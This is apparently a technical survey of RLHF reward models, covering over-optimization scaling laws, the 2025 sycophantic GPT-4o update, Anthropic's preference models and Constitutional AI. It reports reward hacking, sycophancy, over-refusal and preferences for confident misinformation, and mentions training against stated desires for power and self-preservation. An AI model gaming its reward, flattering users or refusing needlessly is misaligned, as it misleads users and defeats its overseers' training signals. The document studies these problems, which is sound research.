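To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests the models learned mostly shared preferences rather than individual habits. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the preferences of people in general.

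The reward model had 72.4% accuracy, and contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The highest accuracy a model could reach depends on how the contractors' disagreement was spread across pairs. If they found every pair equally hard, a model that always predicted the majority view would match their choices 84% of the time. If they agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could do better than 72.6%. The real limit lies somewhere between these figures, so the reward model may have nearly reached it or fallen as much as 11 points short.

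OpenAI also used the reward model's scores outside reinforcement learning, to choose among versions of the fine-tuned model. That model began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by its loss on new text, but its reward scores and human ratings kept improving, so OpenAI trained it for 16 epochs.

The finished 175-billion-parameter model beat the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. However, OpenAI's instructions to contractors changed between training and the final evaluation. The reward model learned from the judgments of contractors who were told to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluation, contractors were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers say is what they really cared about.

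### Measuring over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had seen quality rise and then fall, but mapping the curve would have taken a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model and whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

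They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Two formulas described the gold score's change from its starting value, one for picking the best of *n* responses and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and its gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

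If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. The whole gain would disappear at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million responses. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* quality after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

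Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so policies could optimize against them for longer before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave no improvement over one, while four times as much data helped substantially.

Other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence and it didn't exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes. They also found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

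Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain why quality falls instead of leveling off. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, both normally distributed around zero. A response that scores 2.0 then has an expected quality of 1.0, and one that scores 4.0 has an expected quality of 2.0. Half the apparent gain is noise, but more optimization still helps. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong on unfamiliar responses. For instance, it might have learned that longer answers are better from data in which no answer was too long.

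This explanation supports the old advice to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If a developer covers the same distance in *k* equal stages with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. This assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

The gold model was itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and it may have shared some of their errors. Because the experiments treated its labels as correct, they could not have detected errors in the labels themselves, such as those behind the copying problem of 2019.

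### How later work revised the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also applies to direct preference optimization and similar methods. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so longer responses can't be the only cause of over-optimization.

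Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for the largest gain that a policy can achieve with *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and if quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many responses is only slightly better than the best of half as many. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit.

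More data therefore adds very little room to optimize. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for *M* itself. Plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. These results are strong evidence for logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root. The researchers selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the rule remains untested in reinforcement learning.

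The new rule mostly supplements Gao and colleagues' curves. It limits how high the peak can be but doesn't explain the fall afterwards. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, and optimizing against it never does harm. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, so developers still have to find the peak.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update, 2025

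On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this weakened the influence of what it called its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

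A second signal can have this effect when scores are added together. Suppose the primary reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and the more flattering response B a score of 0.5, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives A 0 and B 2.0. If the developer adds the scores, B wins by 2.5 to 2.0, although neither model has changed. It isn't clear from OpenAI's explanation how it combined its signals.

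OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that offline evaluations didn't detect the problem and that some testers felt the model was slightly "off," but users in live trials liked it. Those trials were hardly an independent check, since they too relied on users' immediate reactions. In a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT project and since left OpenAI, said he thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

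OpenAI's account of the incident is much less detailed than its InstructGPT paper. It doesn't specify whether the primary signal came from a scalar Bradley-Terry model, how large that model was, how accurately it predicted people's choices or how much weight each signal had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy exploited errors in a reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or whether the reward model correctly predicted that users would give flattery a thumbs-up.

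## Anthropic's preference models from 2021 to Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its scalar reward models preference models. The early ones have the same basic design as OpenAI's and differ mainly in the source of their comparisons. Anthropic first used votes and edits from public websites, then conversations with crowdworkers, and finally the judgements of another language model.

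### When comparisons help more than imitation

Askell and colleagues worked with transformers of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. They first asked when a preference model is worth training instead of using imitation learning, a simpler method that trains a language model to write the better text in each pair and ignores the worse one. An imitation model can choose between two responses by picking the one whose tokens have the higher average log-probability.

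They compared preference models with imitation on nine tasks. In three of them, quality is a matter of degree: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and deciding which of two situations is more pleasant. In the other six, an answer is either right or wrong, such as whether a program passes its tests. Preference models were much more accurate than imitation on the three graded tasks and improved somewhat faster with model size. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the two methods hardly differed.

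This makes sense because imitation needs good examples. When quality varies by degree, developers must either train the model on only the best texts, which leaves little data, or include many mediocre ones. They avoid this choice when answers are either right or wrong, because every correct answer is a good example.

For the programming task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests, then had preference models and imitation models pick the best of up to 100 programs. The two kinds of model did about equally well. In some runs, choosing from more programs made the chosen one less likely to be correct, an early sign of the over-optimization that OpenAI later measured. This parity between the two kinds of model may not hold when data are scarce. Askell and colleagues cite a study of mathematics problems in which a model trained to recognize correct solutions benefited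 more from extra data than an imitation model did. That study had only thousands of problems, whereas Anthropic's models had already been trained on millions of Python files.

### Pretraining on public votes and edits

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining. It comes after ordinary language model pretraining and before training on the comparisons that developers actually care about. The data came from three public sources:

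| Source | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Answer with more upvotes, or accepted by the questioner | Another answer to the same question |
| Reddit | Comment with more upvotes | Another comment at the same point in a discussion |
| Wikipedia | Section after an editor removed suspected vandalism | The vandalized section |

Anthropic gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the questioner had accepted it. An answer with seven upvotes scores 3, or 4 if accepted. Anthropic sampled two answers with different scores. The logarithm stops small differences between popular answers from counting as preferences.

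The most surprising finding was that this stage worked better when the models didn't learn the rankings directly. The researchers put a label in front of each text and turned every comparison into two. If A is better than B, the new pairs are

$$\text{GOOD:}A \succ \text{BAD:}A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{BAD:}B \succ \text{GOOD:}B$$

Both sequences in a new pair contain the same text, so the model has to learn which label fits that text. Anything the text adds to both scores cancels, just as a prompt shift does. This "binarization" therefore turns a comparison into two judgements of good or bad, much like those made by the classifiers that Sun and colleagues later tested as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the original rankings, and after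 5,000 pairs they were about 2 points more accurate.

The researchers suspect that a detailed ranking is harder to unlearn than a binary split. Stack Exchange voters may rank answers quite differently from people judging summaries, and a model that has learned the first order has to undo it to learn the second. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. They pretrained models on increasingly scrambled versions of the order, then trained them on the original. Models pretrained on more scrambled versions learned the original less efficiently, and with enough scrambling they did worse than models with no pretraining. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order. A ranking very close to the final task would therefore be better than binarization, but developers rarely have one.

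The other important ingredient was an imitation loss on the better text in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

Askell and colleagues set both weights to 1. Pretraining with the preference loss alone helped when there were few examples of the new task, but with more examples the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. Pretraining with the imitation loss alone made little difference. Only using both losses together helped consistently. They suggest that a model trained purely on preferences picks up superficial clues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that predicting text forces it to use features that matter more for language.

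With 500 pairs from the new task, the full method substantially improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. Large models benefited less with 5,000 pairs, as one would expect if the stage mainly makes up for missing data. The benefit also carried over to tasks that had little in common with the websites.

Pretraining pairs can also come from sources other than votes. In another test, the researchers kept the better Reddit comments and replaced the worse ones with text from a language model. These pairs worked better for two tasks that contain machine-written text, but results on ethical questions were mixed. The model may partly have learned to recognize machine-written text, which would be less useful when a language model wrote both responses.

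### Collecting helpful and harmful conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this pretraining for a general assistant. Crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which Anthropic treated as the rejected response.

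The data arrived in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a long prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a preference model usually picking the best of 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies from reinforcement learning, updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

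Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing, not for how well their choices matched the researchers', and they agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time on average. OpenAI's closely supervised summarization labellers had reached 77% on their narrower task. Anthropic hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would make up for the noise. It discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

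Some of the crowdworkers' errors were probably systematic. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. A preference model can learn a consistent mistake like this one as easily as a real preference.

### Accuracy, calibration and honest answers

On helpfulness, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithms of model size and dataset size. Bai and colleagues fitted this formula, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons:

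$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model size adds 0.5. OpenAI's summarization models gained about as much from each doubling of data (1.1 points) but far more from each doubling of size (1.8 points). With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, which is 4,000 times bigger. The smallest model would need almost 50 times as much data to match the largest, assuming the trend continued.

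The trend did not hold when Bai and colleagues trained the same models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so no simple formula fit the results.

Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score gap predicted. This is a fairly minor problem for typical responses, but the scores became less reliable near the top of the range. The final preference model was 74% accurate on replies from the original assistant, 70% on replies picked by an earlier preference model, and 67% on replies from the trained policies. Better replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them.

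Large preference models learned helpfulness and harmlessness together more easily than small ones. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because refusing a request often looks harmless but unhelpful. A model trained on a mix of the two could learn both. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and by only 1.5% for the largest.

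Anthropic also tested the preference models on 221 comparisons its staff had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75% that researchers at Google had reported on the same test.

The preference model's worst mistakes were about honesty. In three cases, it confidently preferred a polished answer with misleading information to an admission of ignorance. The most extreme example was a question about how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other response gave a detailed explanation but put the total number of electors at 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. The preference model strongly favoured the second response.

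Bai and colleagues point out that the example may have been unfamiliar to the model, because people wrote these responses while the training data contained only text from language models. But the mistake also fits the crowdworkers' preferences. If they seldom check facts, they will usually prefer a detailed false answer to an honest "I don't know", and a well-calibrated model will predict that.

### Testing a policy with the other half of the data

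To check for reward hacking without asking people to judge every version of the policy, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the policy on rewards from the first model only and used the second to score the same responses, much as a test set is used to check a classifier. Because each preference model's scores have an arbitrary zero, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of responses before comparing the two.

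For the largest models, the two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's score rose above the second's, so some of the apparent improvement came from quirks of one half of the data. Policies trained with larger preference models were less prone to this problem. When the researchers used a small preference model to train a small policy, the largest preference models eventually gave the policy's outputs low scores.

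The method detects only errors that the two models don't share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the same assistants, so a preference for confident misinformation would appear in both, and the two scores could rise together while answers became less honest. The split-half test is an easy way to check for overfitting, but agreement between the two models is weak evidence that a policy has improved.

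The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of their final policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but clearly less than the preference model had predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the policy added one reply to a conversation written by other models during training, but talked with a person for several turns in the test. When the researchers scored the test conversations with the preference model, its predictions were closer to the crowdworkers' choices but still too high.

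Their main remedy was the weekly retraining that produced the third batch of comparisons. Since this also increased the amount of data, they ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One came only from the first batch, and the other contained equal shares of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit came from the kind of data as well as the amount.

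### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of training, the preference score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so doubling the gain in score required about four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small changes. Suppose training changes the probability of each response *y* from π₀(*y*) by a small amount δ(*y*). The gain in expected reward and the divergence are

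$$\Delta R = \sum_y \delta(y)\,r(y), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

When a small amount of probability δ moves from one response to another, the average reward changes in proportion to δ, and the divergence from the starting probabilities grows roughly in proportion to δ². Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0 and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Moving 0.05 of the probability from C to A raises the average reward by 0.15 and gives a divergence of 0.010. Moving 0.10 doubles the gain in reward to 0.30 but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.041.

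The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the same preference model supplied the rewards. The researchers suggest that developers could use a short run with a small policy to predict how much reward a larger one will gain. They also ask whether a straight line means that training only selects among things the model could already do, but say the question may be ill-defined.

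Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold model later showed that a straight line doesn't mean quality is rising steadily. The KL penalty did little to constrain Anthropic's policies. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Replacing human labels for harm

Some of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The harmlessness data encouraged this. Crowdworkers had always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so later turns contained few examples of how to handle a dangerous request well, and a policy could easily score highly by refusing.

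Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, dropped human labels for harmlessness and relied on a short list of written principles, the constitution. In a first stage, a helpful model criticized and rewrote its own harmful responses, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The second stage trained a preference model in these steps:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.
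2. Another language model, the feedback model, received the conversation and both responses as a multiple-choice question. The question included one of 16 principles, chosen at random, such as picking the response that a wise and ethical person would more likely give.
3. Software read the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1. These became soft labels.
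4. The researchers combined the results with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one preference model on everything. AI labels made up 57% of the data.

Soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

The researchers also let the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, a method called chain-of-thought. This made its choices more accurate but spoiled the probabilities. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually stated which option was better, so it gave that option a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which means replacing any probability above an upper limit or below a lower one with the limit itself:

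| Treatment of a label of 0.98 | Label used | Target score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.4 |

The narrowest range, 40% to 60%, worked best, and without clamping the policies learned more extreme responses. With these limits, nearly every label becomes either 40% or 60%, so it shows which response the feedback model preferred but little about how confident it was. Clamping mainly stops the preference model from learning very large differences in harmlessness.

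To test the AI's judgements, the researchers added 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, to the earlier 221. On the combined test, large language models with chain-of-thought performed nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them. Averaging the answers from five chains of reasoning improved the results slightly further.

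### Results of Constitutional AI

Crowdworkers judged the policies trained with AI labels to be less harmful than equally helpful policies trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chain-of-thought made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The policies trained with AI labels almost never evaded a question and usually explained their objections to a harmful request.

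The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. When collecting the human labels, Anthropic asked crowdworkers only which response was more harmful, and they often favored evasive ones. For the final evaluation, it told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this change probably lowered the older policies' scores. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace tens of thousands of human ones, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels' source from that of better instructions.

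AI labels didn't prevent over-optimization. Policies that trained too long became harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and drawing from all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using the same principle for every label. Changing a principle is also much quicker than collecting new human comparisons.

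In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how detailed the principles need to be. They trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model to discourage five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, using four principles for each trait. They trained a second model using principles that amounted, roughly, to doing what would be best for humanity.

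Both models were better than Anthropic's standard preference models at rejecting statements that expressed the traits, and the specific model was slightly better than the general one. The general model also detected ordinary harmful content better than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy trained with the general model was almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the usual constitution. However, a shorter constitution relies more on the feedback model's interpretation of what is good for humanity, which is hard to inspect. Kundu and colleagues consider this a significant drawback. Detailed principles also gave finer control over particular harms.

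### Do the preference models reward flattery?

Claude 2 followed Constitutional AI in using human judgements for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined Claude 2's preference model for sycophancy. It used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared responses that agreed with the user to responses that corrected the mistake.

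The preference model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the most difficult misconceptions it chose the agreeing response 45% of the time. The tests were severe because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing responses to each prompt and used a related preference model to pick the most convincing one. The 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, since a bare correction lacks detail. The 45% is better evidence of a preference for agreement, because both responses gave reasons.

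Crowdworkers made similar mistakes, so more labels of this kind would not fully solve the problem. The workers generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary responses reduced how often the assistant changed an answer to suit the user's opinion or repeated the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often, and to give kinder feedback more often on arguments the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been the only cause.

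Sharma and colleagues also scored responses with the same preference model after adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. This made the chosen responses less sycophantic without retraining the model. The result suggests that the network could often identify the more truthful response but gave truthfulness too little weight by default.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" investigated the source of sycophancy by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a response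 more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that flattery is a smaller part of the human data. It separated justified from unjustified agreement, since agreeing with a correct statement isn't flattery. The researchers used a language model to grade 18,060 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The two responses were equally agreeable in the other 39.6%.

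The difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. It was also smaller when the stakes were high, but it reached 14.7 points on contested moral questions, where siding with the user may be a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data don't support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward from the many cases where agreeing was right, and then also agree in cases where agreeing is wrong.

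These findings are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. A weak preference in the data can have a large effect when a policy is optimized for the highest score, or when the highest-scoring response is picked from thousands. On the most difficult misconceptions, using Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic still gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

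### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

The study of Claude 2 confirms that a preference model supplied rewards for a released Claude model, and describes the two kinds of labels used to train that preference model. Anthropic has since put more emphasis on the written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that it plays "a crucial role in our training process."

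That statement doesn't show whether a scalar Bradley-Terry model still supplies part of Claude's reward, or how much weight such a model would have. A constitution can guide the writing of examples for supervised fine-tuning, the labels for a preference model, or a language model that grades responses directly.

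## Rescaling and transforming scores before reinforcement learning

Anthropic's researchers used the preference model's score directly as the reward for their 2022 assistant, and admitted there was "no good reason" to do so beyond following earlier work. They suspected penalizing bad behaviour more heavily would improve the assistant's worst responses, but didn't try it.

The Bradley-Terry loss trains scores to predict choices, but it doesn't make a one-point gain equally valuable everywhere on the scale, so developers often change the scores before reinforcement learning. A linear change shifts all the scores or stretches them evenly. A nonlinear change makes a point worth more in some parts of the scale than in others.

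### Offsets and a standard spread

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model. During their summarization runs, they started each retraining from a new random head, so without a fixed scale the rewards could have jumped from one retraining to the next. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly ran the initial policy on every training prompt to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, then used those estimates throughout training to keep rewards from different models comparable.

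For InstructGPT, OpenAI only shifted the scores, adding an offset so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0. Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries and stored the offset in the score head's bias, which the Bradley-Terry loss never changes. They found that the level of the scores varied with the random seed used in training. Across four reward models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation set had a standard deviation of 2.4, while the scores within each model had a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

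Adding a constant offset to the scores puts fixed rewards, such as the -1 for unfinished summaries, at a sensible level relative to the scores on average, but it can't remove a shift that differs between prompts.

### Why a linear change acts through the KL penalty

Suppose a developer subtracts *m* from every score, divides by *s*, and keeps the KL coefficient β. The policy's objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r - m}{s}\right] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta s\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big) - \frac{m}{s}$$

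The last term is a constant, and multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy for the rescaled scores with coefficient β is therefore the best policy for the original scores with coefficient β*s*.

In the earlier example, the best policy with β = 1 produced A 61% of the time, B 34% and C 5%. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these figures to 40%, 47% and 13%. Halving β as well restores the original percentages.

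If the developer adjusts β to match, a linear change can affect only how smoothly training runs. For example, the value function learns by minimizing squared errors, so doubling all the rewards quadruples its loss. If the developer doesn't adjust β, rescaling also makes the KL penalty stronger or weaker. A running estimate of *s* can change the penalty's strength gradually. If the spread of scores halves during training, the penalty's effective strength halves too.

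Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β automatically, because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. They set a target for the KL divergence and changed β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The scale of the scores then hardly matters in the long run, because β can adjust to match it. If the scores doubled, β could double in about 35 updates.

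### Whitening each minibatch

OpenAI's 2019 code can also rescale the rewards in every minibatch, a step called whitening. This version does the same calculation:

```python
def whiten(x, shift_mean=True):
    m, v = x.mean(), x.var(unbiased=False)
    z = (x - m) / (v + 1e-8) ** 0.5
    return z if shift_mean else z + m
```

Given the scores of A, B and C (2.0, 0.5 and -1.0), the function returns 1.22, 0 and -1.22. With `shift_mean=False`, it adds the original mean back and returns 1.72, 0.50 and -0.72. OpenAI's code uses `shift_mean=False` for rewards but sets the mean to zero for advantages, which are PPO's estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected.

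The code whitens the rewards of individual tokens. Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Whitening divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative weight.

Whitening can, however, change the incentive to write at length. Suppose every summary in a minibatch has 50 tokens and a score of 2.0, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. After whitening, the last token's reward is 7.04, but every other token's reward falls from 0 to -0.10. Ending ten tokens sooner would then increase the total reward as much as raising the score by 0.29 points. If the average reward were negative, each extra token would instead add a small positive reward.

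This may explain what Huang and colleagues found when they trained policies with and without reward whitening. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies did about equally well. Whitening therefore seems to have affected the summaries' length more than their quality.

### Centering scores while training the reward model

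Developers can also control the zero point through the reward model's loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed this in *Helping or Herding?* because they combined the scores of five reward models, hoping that the others would compensate for one model's mistakes. Comparisons leave a free constant for every prompt, and this constant may differ between models. Suppose three models have the same score differences between responses, but on one prompt the second model's scores are all 10 points higher than the first's and the third's are all 10 points lower. The lowest score for each response would then always come from the third model, so taking the minimum would ignore the other two models and no longer be a cautious choice.

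Their solution penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

The paper sets η to 0.01. (It writes the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that it maximizes, which would push the sums away from zero.) For A over C, with scores of 2.0 and -1.0, the penalty is 0.01. If both scores were 7 points higher, the penalty would be 2.25 and would push each score down with a gradient of 0.30, about six times the Bradley-Terry gradient. Shifting the scores to 1.5 and -1.5 would make the penalty zero and keep the gap at 3.0.

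A score of zero is then roughly the midpoint of a typical pair of responses to that prompt. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, described earlier, fixes zero less firmly for each prompt because it squares the average over a whole batch, so a high shift on one prompt can cancel a low shift on another. However, the pairwise penalty also slightly narrows the gaps between scores, because the three pairs formed from responses A, B and C can't all sum to zero unless every score is zero.

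Reward models can be combined without centering if their scores are averaged, because the models' shifts then add the same amount to every response to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the plain mean with the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. They used each to pick the best of 32 or 64 responses, with a larger reward model as the judge. For ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs, the plain mean did best in five of six settings.

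### Normalizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, has no value function. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage from the group's own scores, as in this formula from *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026):

$$a_i = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \hat{\mu}(x)}{\hat{\sigma}(x)}$$

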